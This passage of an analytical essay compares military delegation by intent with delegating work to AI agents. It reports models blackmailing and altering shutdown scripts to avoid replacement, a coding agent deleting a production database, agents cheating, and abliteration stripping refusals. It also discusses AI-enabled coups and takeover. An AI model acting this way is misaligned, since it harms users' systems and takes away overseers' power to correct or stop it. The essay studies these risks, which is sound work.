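0.5 × (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 5.45,

which is slightly more than the five points it costs him. The company commander needs less affection for his men because his decisions have more influence on the outcome. If a good choice of position lowers the chance of a breakthrough by 20 points, it is worth 10 points to him personally.

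An officer's stake in the mission can thus motivate them through self-interest, but ordinary soldiers' motivation mostly has to come from caring about each other. Military sociologists use the term "cohesion" for this attachment.

### Cohesion in two armies

The classic study is by the sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, who asked in 1948 why the German army had fought so stubbornly to the end of the Second World War. They used interrogations of German prisoners, captured documents and monthly opinion polls in prison camps. They concluded that an infantryman's relationships within his company, his "primary group", explained much of why he fought and why he surrendered. They found that Nazi convictions mattered only slightly, and estimated that 10–15% of enlisted men were committed Nazis. The army helped build these ties within companies by pulling whole divisions out of the line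 to refit, so that replacements got to know their comrades before fighting beside them.

But prisoners in Allied hands had good reason to play down their faith in Hitler. According to Library of Social Science's *Great Authors on World War II* (2016), a wartime article by Peter Weidenreich also relied on interrogations but named that faith as a motive alongside comradeship, fear and good leadership. The historian Stephen Fritz cites work by Omer Bartov showing that many soldiers brought ideological beliefs to the war, especially in Russia. Bartov also argued that casualties there destroyed primary groups too quickly for them to explain why units held together. Shils and Janowitz's study shows that comradeship mattered, but it can't establish how much.

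*Cowards and Heroes* (Costa and Kahn, 2001) uses the service records of 31,854 white enlisted men in 303 Union infantry companies of the American Civil War. A deserter had about a 40% chance of getting caught, and the army executed only 147 of roughly 200,000 deserters. More than one in five of the white men who served in the war died, over half of them from disease. Given those odds, a self-interested soldier would have deserted, yet more than 90% did not.

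The companies had about 100 men each, usually from the same area, but some were much more mixed than others. Costa and Kahn measured the mix by the chance that two randomly chosen men had different kinds of job or came from different regions, and by the spread of ages. They then estimated how many men would have deserted if the companies or the war had been different:

| What changes | Predicted share deserting |
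|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.4% |
| Every man in a company comes from the same region | 7.8% |
| Every man has the same kind of job | 4.7% |
| Every man is the same age | 4.2% |
| All three | 1.6% |
| Nobody in the company dies, and the Union wins every major battle | 6.0% |
| Every man volunteered, joined in 1861 and came from a strongly pro-Lincoln county | 5.4% |

The company's make-up mattered more than morale or belief in the cause. The 1.6% is an extrapolation, since no real company was that uniform. *UCLA researchers study social forces shaping human behavior during war*, a Los Angeles Times report on Costa and Kahn's later book, gives a simpler summary: group loyalty counted twice as much as ideology in preventing desertion.

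But similar backgrounds are only a proxy for loyalty. Men from the same town also wrote home about who had deserted, which is closer to punishment than to affection. Having a father, son or brother in the company did not measurably reduce desertion. Danger tended to drive men away, and each extra percentage point of deaths in a company went with a desertion rate nearly 4% higher. Costa and Kahn also cite sociologist Peter Bearman's study of Confederate soldiers from North Carolina, which found more desertion where men came from the same locality. Those men were probably loyal to their home county rather than to the army.

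### When survival pointed the wrong way

In the First World War, many soldiers found that the best way to survive was to cooperate with the enemy. The British sociologist Tony Ashworth studied these "live and let live" truces through diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions. He estimated that they occurred in about a third of all British tours in the trenches (quoted by the activist site Network23). Soldiers had the opportunity for such truces because great battles took up only about a tenth of their time in combat, according to Pan Macmillan's edition of Ashworth's book, *Trench Warfare 1914-18*.

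Robert Axelrod's *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation* uses Ashworth's material to explain how the truces lasted. The same battalions faced each other for long periods, 100 to 400 yards apart. Either side could have shelled the road that brought up the other's rations, but it would then have lost its own rations. When one side broke the truce, the other often fired back two or three shots for each one. Battalions rotated about every eight days, and the departing men explained the truce to their replacements.

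The generals wanted constant pressure because they expected Germany to run out of men first. They could easily stop open fraternization, but they couldn't tell whether a soldier was aiming to miss. In one sector the British fired a gun at the same spot every evening at seven, so punctually that some Germans crept out to watch the shell burst. The shelling looked aggressive to headquarters but signaled to the Germans that the night would be quiet. One unit kept a coil of enemy wire and sent in a piece whenever headquarters wanted proof of a patrol.

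Raids ended the system, though the generals did not quite intend them to. Headquarters ordered parties of 10 to 200 men into the enemy's trenches and could check the result, because a successful raid produced prisoners and a failed one produced casualties, and neither could be faked.

Axelrod treats the truces as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would gain in the short run by shooting but both do better if neither shoots. The statistician Andrew Gelman disputes this, arguing that a soldier who opened fire drew return fire and may have gained nothing even in the short run. If Gelman is right, the soldiers needed no clever strategy to keep the line quiet, and the generals' problem was even harder than Axelrod supposes.

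Either way, these soldiers fully shared the fate of their units. If a general had told them to wear the enemy down and left the method to them, they would have fired the seven o'clock gun. A shared fate makes delegation safer at Corve, where the company's survival depends on stopping the armour, but not where soldiers are most likely to survive by leaving the mission undone.

### An agent with nothing to lose

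The nearest human equivalent of an AI agent in those trenches was the artillery. Gunners were much less exposed to retaliation than the infantry, so they had less to gain from a truce. Infantrymen gave the artillery's forward observers delicacies and asked new ones not to start trouble. Nobody could win over an armed drone this way. If it had orders to shell the ration road, it would do so, and the men in the trench would go hungry.

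For the generals, it is an advantage that an agent does not share the fate of the mission. A drone has no life to lose, so it would not fake a patrol out of fear, though it might still fake one because its training rewarded completed patrols. Fearlessness is a disadvantage when the order is wrong. A company that comes under fire from a wood that was supposed to be empty will stop and report at once. An agent has to recognise from its data that something is wrong, and someone must have trained or told it to treat that as important.

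The easiest substitute is to involve people who do have a stake. The payroll company could ask a clerk whose own salary goes through those servers to review the agent's plan for the cloud bill. She doesn't need to understand snapshots to ask whether everyone will still be paid on the 30th. Similarly, the platoon beside an armed drone could have the right to stop it from firing. That would give the infantry formal influence over fire, which it once got informally with cake, although it could also bring back the truces.

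### Sending what one can afford to lose

Worry about losing their soldiers restrains commanders. Nichols regards the absence of this worry as one of the attractions of agents, because commanders who trust agents when out of contact can accept more risk. He advises sending "the model you can afford to lose", mainly with capture in mind. An enemy who captures a small, publicly available model learns almost nothing new, but one who captures a secret model gains its abilities and the tactics it has learned.

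For a minefield or a jammed reconnaissance route, sending a machine instead of soldiers is plainly good. But a mission can also endanger other people. Suppose a raid is worth 10 to the commander and has a 20% chance of going wrong, which would cause a harm of 60 to the raiding party and another 60 to nearby villagers. A commander who sends soldiers and ignores the villagers counts an expected loss of 0.2 × 60 = 12, which is more than the raid is worth, so he calls it off. With drones, the loss he counts is close to zero and he goes ahead, though the villagers' expected loss is still 12. His concern for the soldiers had been protecting the villagers by accident. A commander who counted both harms would call off the raid in both cases, so the remedy is to make commanders explicitly count the harm to others before they send a machine.

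The effect on wider conflicts is less clear. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran war games with national security professionals and found that they were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft on risky missions. But they also retaliated less when the other side shot down a drone. Similarly, after Iran destroyed an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a strike, saying the likely deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. More missions with milder reactions could make war more or less likely.

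### If an agent wanted to continue

An agent built to value its own continued existence would have something to lose, but it would not necessarily have a stake in the mission. Soldiers in the trenches avoided fighting because they valued their lives. An agent that valued its existence might similarly avoid retraining and shutdown, and hiding its mistakes could be its safest course.

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether models would blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to prevent their own replacement. In some versions, the new model would pursue the same goal as the old one, so replacement threatened only the old model's continuation, not the mission. Models from several developers still resorted to blackmail in many of these runs. They did not when there was neither a replacement nor a conflict over goals.

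Palisade Research, a non-profit group, gave models a series of maths problems that year and warned them that a script would shut their computer down before they had finished. Some models altered the script and carried on, and in a minority of runs they did so even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suggested that the models were responding to conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, rather than trying to preserve themselves. When the two researchers clearly told the models they tested that the shutdown came first, the models stopped resisting.

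The two explanations call for different remedies. A clear order of priorities fixes a conflict between instructions, but a model that valued its own survival might follow it only when it expected someone to check. Newer models do much better in these scenarios, and Anthropic's now almost never blackmail anyone in them. However, developers have trained against this kind of behaviour, and newer models more often suspect that they are being tested. Nobody has shown that today's agents want to survive in the way a soldier does, but the tests give a reason not to add that desire on purpose.

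### Identity in place of a stake

Many people do careful work with nothing at risk, because they would think less of themselves if they didn't. The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton included this motive in a 2005 model of organizations, using the US Military Academy at West Point as one example. In their model, someone who identifies with an organization loses something by falling short of its ideals. Someone who doesn't identify with it has an ideal of doing the minimum, so working hard feels like a loss.

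In a simplified version, hard work costs an employee *e*, departing from one's own ideal costs *t*, and hard work raises the chance of a bonus *b* by *q*. An insider works hard if

*qb* + *t* > *e*,

while an outsider does so only if *qb* > *e* + *t*. With *e* at 10, *t* at 6 and *q* at 0.5, the insider needs a bonus above 8 and the outsider one above 32. If *t* is more than 10, the insider works hard for no bonus at all. Akerlof and Kranton also suggest that strict supervision can turn insiders into outsiders, which partly explains why officers who are used to mission command resent a superior who checks everything.

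Identity is a more promising substitute for shared fate in AI agents than a desire to survive. It still works when the agent is out of contact, and an agent can hold to a standard of conduct without caring whether it will exist next week. Developers already attempt something like this when they train a model on a description of its character, although an older Claude model behaved worse when the AI in a test had a name other than Claude.

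It also matters what the agent identifies with. The North Carolina deserters and the truce-keepers had strong identities. An agent trained to think of itself as one that always finishes the job may treat a limit as an obstacle. Making honest reporting part of the agent's character would be safer, so that stopping at 14% and saying so counts as doing the job well.

### Soldiers who refuse

The truces frustrated the generals, but they spared men whose deaths might have achieved nothing. Soldiers' willingness to disobey has sometimes protected whole populations. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had seized power wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin and thousands of unarmed supporters had gathered. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

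Anyone who wants to seize or keep power illegally has so far needed many people to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in their 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups that AI could remove this check. A leader with enough capable AI systems would need far fewer people, particularly if the systems were loyal to that leader personally, openly or in secret. Daniel Filan's interview with Davidson about the paper, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), begins with how people stage coups without AI, which is the right comparison.

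The strength of the check can depend heavily on how many people the plotter needs. Suppose a coup needs 20 unit commanders, each has a 10% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the probability that all 20 comply is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If obedient AI agents replace 15 of them, the probability rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Real commanders watch each other, so one refusal can lead to several more, or a few who comply can lead the rest to do the same.

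One reply is that human soldiers are a poor check on unlawful orders. Soldiers carry out most coups. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army imprisoned him, and other commanders' troops killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more. AI systems trained to refuse unlawful orders could be more reliable than officers who fear prison or hope for promotion. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves want AI systems to follow the law, refuse to help with coups and be audited for hidden loyalties.

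Whether such refusals last depends on who controls the model. Nichols removes them from his own models with a technique called abliteration, which suppresses the internal patterns that produce refusals, and he thinks military engineers should be able to do the same. He wants this for ordinary missions, because a model that won't discuss weapons is of little use to an army. He would also fine-tune the models on the law of war and have certifying officials from the services test them before release. But a plotter who controlled the engineers and the officials could use the same technique to remove the remaining refusals, whereas no one could remove the Alpha officers' objections overnight. It would be safer to give a body outside the chain of command, such as a court or a legislative committee, a veto over changes to what a military model will refuse.

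Refusal also has to be compatible with control. Most developers want a model that may refuse openly but not resist replacement. Such a model would be in Xu's position, because the commander could remove it and look for another. Its refusal would still cause delay and might alert people, but it would stop a coup only if the available replacements also refused. Letting the model resist replacement would make the check stronger, but it would also create a weapon that nobody can reliably switch off.

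A contributor to a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that such a coup is dangerous for the plotter too. Someone who seizes power with AI has to trust the systems to do it and can't easily use people to control them at the same time, which would make it easier for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. This might make a cautious plotter hesitate, but it would not deter a reckless one, and everyone else would then face the risk of both a coup and an AI takeover.

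The check matters most when a government uses force against its own people, and much less when it clears mines or carries supplies. A country could therefore keep AI agents out of armed policing and domestic deployments while using them freely elsewhere. This would weaken it little against foreign enemies. But the ban would protect its citizens only while someone could stop the government from lifting it.

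## What changes when subordinates act at machine speed and in many copies?

The officers who refused to storm the Russian parliament had hours to think it over, and each had to make up his own mind. Commanders depend on both facts more than they usually realise. A subordinate's mistake usually unfolds slowly enough for somebody to call him back, and the officer in the next sector probably isn't making the same one. AI agents can act within seconds, and thousands may run the same model.

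### Damage before anyone can step in

While a mistake is under way, the harm it does is roughly

damage = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to stop).

If a company marches towards the wrong ridge at four kilometres an hour, and its battalion commander needs 15 minutes to notice and radio, the company will have gone one kilometre out of its way. Software can go wrong so fast that no human can react in time.

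On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, kept trading after its customers' orders were complete. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US stock market regulator, describes the failure. The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a marker on the new type of order switched it on. The old code had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the code, so it no longer stopped.

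In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff took too long to notice the fault and to stop it. From 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails naming the old code, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a huge position growing in one account and couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its engineers looked for the fault while the program went on trading. While doing so, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started running the old code too.

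The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. If an automatic stop had halted the program at that point, Knight would have lost about $140,000, assuming the same 7% loss on its positions. If a person had noticed and stopped the program after a minute, Knight would still have lost about $10 million.

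Knight's program had no goals and made no judgements, so the case is evidence about speed and not about AI. It also shows that a stake in the outcome doesn't guarantee care. The SEC (2013) announced a penalty of $12 million, less than 3% of what the mistake had already cost Knight. Even without a penalty, the firm had a strong reason to avoid such a loss, yet it had never required a second technician to check the installation.

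An AI agent had a much faster accident on 24 April 2026. It wiped the database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, in nine seconds, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a credential didn't match. It did not stop to ask. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), it tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, which set off a 30-hour crisis for PocketOS and its customers.

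TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports that Crane blamed the systems around the model more than the model itself. One command could erase a volume without confirmation, the backups sat on the same volume as the live data, and the agent's access reached well beyond the staging environment. He has a point, but a contractor who met a mismatched credential would probably have asked about it. The data loss required both the weak safeguards and the agent's failure to ask.

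The cloud provider, Railway, later recovered the data. According to Railway's own account, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a person who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, while a program that sent the same command directly had none. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to both. This gives people two days to notice what an agent did, without slowing the agent down. Two days may still be too short. 24 April was a Friday, and a deletion on a Friday afternoon becomes final on Sunday, before most offices reopen.

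Watching an agent is a poor substitute for such a delay. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's complaint that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in that time. The only source is a Reddit post that has since disappeared. If the post was accurate, the agent deleted an average of about 468 files a second, and a developer who was watching and stopped it after ten seconds would have lost more than 4,600.

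A limit of 20 deletions an hour would hardly delay the payroll company's agent, which has until Friday to finish. Limiting an agent's speed is a much greater disadvantage when an enemy is also moving fast.

### The Patriot batteries

Long before people talked about AI agents, the US Army had an air defence system, the Patriot, that could fire faster than its crew could think. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen.

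*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this came about. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s and had warned the Army about its automatic mode in 1992. The mode's designers had adapted it from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit, but Patriot batteries had to operate at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft.

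The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the campaign and nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. The batteries also shot at two friendly aircraft, which is only about one for every 20,000 flights but two of their 11 targets. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a tiny error rate makes a large share of the alarms false. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that any aircraft over Iraq was almost by definition American or British. A crew could have drawn the same conclusion, but the Army had trained its crews to trust the software.

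The second shooting is more instructive for command by intent because it happened after the Army had added a safeguard. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that a battery in automatic mode couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false missile track, and the officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted them prepared to fire, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired at once. There was no real target to intercept, and the missile homed in on the F-18.

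A human gun crew given the same command would have loaded and waited for the order to fire. The officer either didn't know or had forgotten that the automated system would fire without one. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

The general who asked for Hawley's help wanted to know how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is that people are very bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and that a poorly trained crew turns an automatic system into a fully autonomous one, whatever the rules are. Better training would help, but he is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be.

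The official remedies instead increased human control. The Defense Science Board asked for more operator control, and an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) recommended running the systems manually. The Air Force went furthest and forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask for permission, so in Hawley's view this removed the Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the rule would have done.

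Letting the machine fire by itself at missiles but requiring human approval for aircraft would have saved neither crew, because the software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F-18 as a ballistic missile. A rule that depends on the machine's own classification fails when that classification is wrong. Safe corridors for returning aircraft, which both the Board and the Army briefing proposed, avoid this weakness, at least for aircraft that keep to them. The battery may not fire into a corridor but can still fire at full speed elsewhere.

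### A thousand officers and a thousand copies

Every Patriot battery ran much the same software, which raises the separate problem that similar systems can fail together. If 1,000 officers each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, independently of one another, an average of ten will fail each day, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 3. If 1,000 copies of an AI agent have the same 1% chance but always fail together, the average is still ten, but the standard deviation is about 99, because all 1,000 fail on about one day in 100 and none fail on the other days.

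If officers fail independently of one another, an army that keeps 30 in reserve can almost always replace those who fail. AI agents that share the same model or flaw can fail together, which is called correlated failure. If officers failed this way, the same reserve would be far larger than the army needed on most days, but far too small when many failed at once.

Real cases lie between the two. With *ρ* again measuring how alike the results are, the standard deviation for *n* subordinates who each fail with probability *p* is

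√(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)).

| *ρ* | Average failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 70 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

A correlation of just 0.01 more than triples the spread, and the correlation among officers is surely higher, because they go to the same schools. In August 1914, French officers shared a belief in attacking, and they led their men into the same disaster along much of the frontier. Shared schooling lets a commander write short orders, but it also leads his subordinates to make the same mistakes.

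Copies of an agent don't behave exactly alike, because the software picks each word partly at random and small differences add up over a long task. Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of its hacking exercise in only some runs, though it attacked every time Järviniemi and colleagues restarted it from the same fully clarified summary.

Copies even have an advantage when a plan needs every part to work. If an operation needs all 1,000 subordinates to succeed, independent officers who are each 99% reliable have about one chance in 23,000, while equally reliable copies that succeed or fail together have a 99% chance. Armies avoid such plans because at least one human subordinate is almost certain to fail. A commander with reliable copies could attempt one, but with a 1% chance that every copy fails at once.

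Using different models doesn't solve the problem, because they make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice tests and a job-applicant screening task. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, random errors would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models improve, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that make similar mistakes to its own.

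Both studies used models that are now old, and neither measured agents on long tasks. Some of the agreement may also come from errors in the tests, since two good models will both be marked wrong where the answer key is wrong. The results still suggest that models tend to make the same mistakes, which matters for a firm that uses one model to check another. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in 5% of tasks. If a checker independently misses one mistake in ten, harmful mistakes get through in 0.5% of tasks. If it misses 60% of the mistakes because it shares the agent's blind spots, and a tenth of the rest, they get through in 3.2% of tasks, more than six times as many.

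Mixing models can also increase cheating. Based on Gray Swan's cheating rates, a firm that replaced half of its GPT-6.2 Astra agents with Claude Fable 5.2 would triple its average rate, to about 2.5%. That increase might be worth accepting to avoid a day on which every agent fails, but only if the two models fail on different days. A lock on the backups, or a clerk who asks whether everyone will be paid, has fewer weaknesses in common with an AI agent than another AI agent does.

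### One repair reaches every copy

An army that discovers a flaw in its officer training has to retrain its officers one course at a time. Suppose the flaw gives each of 1,000 officers a 1% chance of failing in any week, and the school can retrain 20 a week. The army will see about 250 more failures before it finishes. If the subordinates are instead 1,000 copies of one agent with the same failure rate, and the developer corrects the model after a week, there will be about ten more failures.

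The Patriot case shows how slowly training and staffing practices can change. Hawley wrote his warning 11 years before the shootings. In 2017, 14 years after them, he found that training was still too short and that the Army still moved crews to other jobs before they became proficient. Railway, by contrast, changed its delete command for every customer within days of the PocketOS accident.

A bad repair reaches every copy just as quickly. Knight's engineers spread the fault from one server to eight while trying to undo it. The usual precaution is to change a few copies first and watch them. Knight had also installed its new code on a few servers at a time, over several days, which is how one server was missed without anyone noticing. So a firm that updates its agents in stages also needs a list of which version each one is running.

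### Orders that pass through many hands

Large numbers of agents also need direction, which increasingly comes from another agent. If each handover preserves the intent 95% of the time, the intent survives two handovers about 90% of the time, five about 77% and ten about 60%. For it to survive five handovers 90% of the time, each would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

Intent can be lost between agents without an obvious mistake. The head of operations might tell the main agent to cut the cloud bill by a fifth without disrupting payroll. The main agent tells a storage agent to save $5,000 a month without disrupting service. The storage agent tells a third agent to delete any files nobody has opened for a year. The third agent then deletes the backups, even though each order was a fair summary of the one above it for the task at hand.

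*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses a term from management theory, the "zone of indifference", to explain how delegation to AI agents can fail. The zone is the range of orders that a subordinate who accepts someone's authority carries out without thinking. The paper argues that it is wide for today's AI systems, because a model complies with anything that doesn't trigger its safety training. Each agent in a chain can then become an "unthinking router" that passes a slightly wrong order on to the next. The paper calls for agents that can recognise when an order is permissible but doubtful in context, and then challenge it or ask a person.

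Even imperfect challenges would help. If agents caught half of the garbled orders and had them corrected, each handover would succeed 97.5% of the time, and five in a row would preserve the intent 88% of the time. But every challenge that reaches a person takes attention, and Tomašev and colleagues expect overseers who get too many to start approving by habit, as testers of Claude Code did. They propose letting routine orders flow and adding friction only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. They offer a design but no experiments, so it is not yet known how well agents could tell which orders need the friction.

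The number of handovers depends on the span of control, which is how many subordinates one superior can effectively direct. With 1,000 agents at the bottom and a 95% chance at each handover, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Subordinates per superior | Handovers from top to bottom | Chance that the intent survives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 3 | 86% |
| 32 | 2 | 90% |

Wide spans require fewer handovers, but a superior with 32 subordinates has less time for each. If haste lowers the chance that each handover preserves the intent to 88%, two hasty handovers preserve it no better than five careful ones. Tomašev and colleagues stress that the right span depends on the task and on how much reliability matters, and that computing power and response time limit a central AI agent's span too.

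Answering questions soon limits how many agents one person can supervise. If each agent asks six questions a day and a good answer takes five minutes, 16 agents fill an eight-hour day. One person can supervise many more drones if they seldom ask questions. The Pentagon's research agency reportedly found that one person could control 110 of them 97% of the time. The other 3% is about 14 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and is likely to fall when something is happening.

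In mission command, every officer in a long chain should know the intent of the commander two levels up. Agents can go further, because software can easily attach the head of operations' original order, word for word, to every order below it, whereas no army could bring every platoon leader to the general's briefing. The third agent then reads "without disrupting payroll" before it deletes anything. This works less well between firms, because a firm may not want to show its plans to an outside agent, and it doesn't help if an agent reads the original order and ignores it.

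Copies of one model may also lose less of an order's meaning along the chain than the 95% figure suggests, because they interpret the same phrase in the same way. For the same reason, if the first agent misunderstands the order, agents further down are unlikely to notice.

Responsibility also becomes more diffuse as a task passes down the chain. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and get fresh authority from a person. An agent has no money to pay damages, so the first option works only if a firm backs its liability. The second is simpler, and it gives the head of operations a chance to see the order to delete old files before it takes effect. Tomašev and colleagues also want each agent to pass on only the permissions that the next one needs. If the main agent can't delete backups,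 no agent below it can use its authority to delete them, even if an order is garbled on the way down.

### Writing the whole intent beforehand

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, thinks war will soon leave no time for questions, challenges or new authority. In Small Wars Journal's *Humanity’s Last Order* (2026), he imagines the opening battles of a war between two countries whose AI systems match people at every mental task. Millions of software agents attack and defend networks while swarms of thousands of drones probe, strike and regroup. If a swarm loses a tenth of its drones on its first target, a command agent reassigns the rest, and agents with more authority can overrule that agent. A side that slowed down to let people intervene would lose.

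Lacey concludes that people must give all their orders before the fighting begins. They would still decide whether to start a war, though the systems could defend themselves without waiting for a human decision. All their other instructions would go into a commander's intent, probably tens of thousands of pages long, which officers and AI systems would write together and test in thousands of simulations.

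He concedes that these systems would pursue the intent "ruthlessly and without moral or humane considerations". Earlier war plans could leave out such considerations because commanders trusted human officers to make morally correct decisions, but people would have to write those considerations into plans for machines.

This concession weakens the argument more than Lacey acknowledges. A 20,000-page document is less like a statement of intent than like the detailed war plans Moltke distrusted. The machines could choose their methods, so it would still be delegation of a kind, but the people writing it would have to foresee every way a method could be monstrous.

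They would also struggle to keep the order consistent. Twenty thousand pages make about 200 million pairs, and if one pair in a million conflicts, the order contains 200 contradictions. A general who spent two minutes on each page would need 17 working weeks to read it. In practice he would approve an AI system's summary, and there would be parts of the last human order that no human had read.

Lacey could reply that training can supply many of the limits, which would shorten the document. But Mythos 5 had been through alignment training and still attacked people it could identify as real, so the most important limits would need some protection besides the model's own judgement.

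Lacey's claim about time is also too sweeping. Software agents may attack each other in microseconds, and a battery under missile attack has minutes at most. But the Taiwan Strait, one of his examples, is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and a drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour needs nearly 40 minutes to cross it. A person couldn't steer the swarm in that time but could call it back. Lacey treats approving each move and being able to stop the whole operation as the same burden, but only approving each move has to slow the swarm. The power to call it back doesn't slow it unless someone uses that power.

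In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He insisted that an authorized person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*).

Knight's managers had that power for all 45 minutes, but at PocketOS there were only nine seconds in which to use it. The right to stop an agent is useful only if the harm is slow enough for a person to intervene, or if a machine intervenes for them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest automatic circuit breakers, which cancel the permissions of an agent and every agent below it as soon as its behaviour looks abnormal. Someone must still choose in advance what counts as abnormal, such as a $2 million position or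 a twentieth deletion.

To that extent Lacey is right that people must give some of their commands in advance. But a list of such limits might run to only a few pages, and people can read, debate and test it. In an office, Nadella's demand and a 48-hour delay on deletions are easy to combine. In war, the stop signal has to get through jamming, and an enemy may forge it. Commanders can make an agent's authority expire unless they renew it, but then an enemy can switch the agent off by jamming the link for long enough.

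Commanders also have to decide what the agent should do after it stops. A reconnaissance drone can fly home. But a Patriot battery that stops during a missile attack lets the missiles through, while one that keeps firing may shoot down another F-18. The crew won't have time to weigh these risks during the attack, so their commanders have to do it beforehand, based on how many friendly aircraft will be flying.

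## Can people delegate by intent to agents more capable than themselves?

Commanders can't intercept a missile themselves, but they can decide in advance when a Patriot battery should stop firing, because they know how many friendly aircraft will be flying, information the battery's software lacks. But AI agents keep getting better at the work people give them, and it is less clear that people can set the purpose and limits for an agent that outperforms them at most of a task.

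"More capable" can mean more skilled, like a surgeon working under a hospital director. It can also mean better informed, like the company commander at Corve, who can see the ground, or more persuasive, like a salesman who knows no more about cars than his customer. A principal can often judge skill by results, and can ask for the evidence behind a claim. Persuasiveness is harder to guard against because it affects how the principal reads both the results and the evidence.

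AI agents have these advantages unevenly. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) finds that Anthropic's newest public model is almost as good as human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but well behind them in some important parts of it. He writes that its weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. Someone directing such an agent may have more expertise than the agent in one step of a task and less in the next, and may not notice the change.

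### Princes and their chiefs of staff

Armies have often put less able people in charge of abler ones, sometimes on purpose. Prussian and later German rulers gave armies to princes for dynastic reasons and paired each prince with a chief of staff, a career planner from the General Staff. The pairing went back to Gebhard von Blücher, who led the Prussians at Waterloo and left most of the planning to his chief of staff, Gneisenau. Blücher reportedly acknowledged Gneisenau's contribution when Oxford made him an honorary doctor in 1814. Crown Prince Frederick William won battles in 1866 and 1870 with Leonhard von Blumenthal as his chief of staff.

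The prince used his rank to settle quarrels between proud generals, and he took responsibility for the result. He didn't have to be able to write the plan or even find its flaws, because the General Staff had trained and selected the chief of staff who wrote it. Without that training and selection, the prince would have been trusting a clever man he knew little about.

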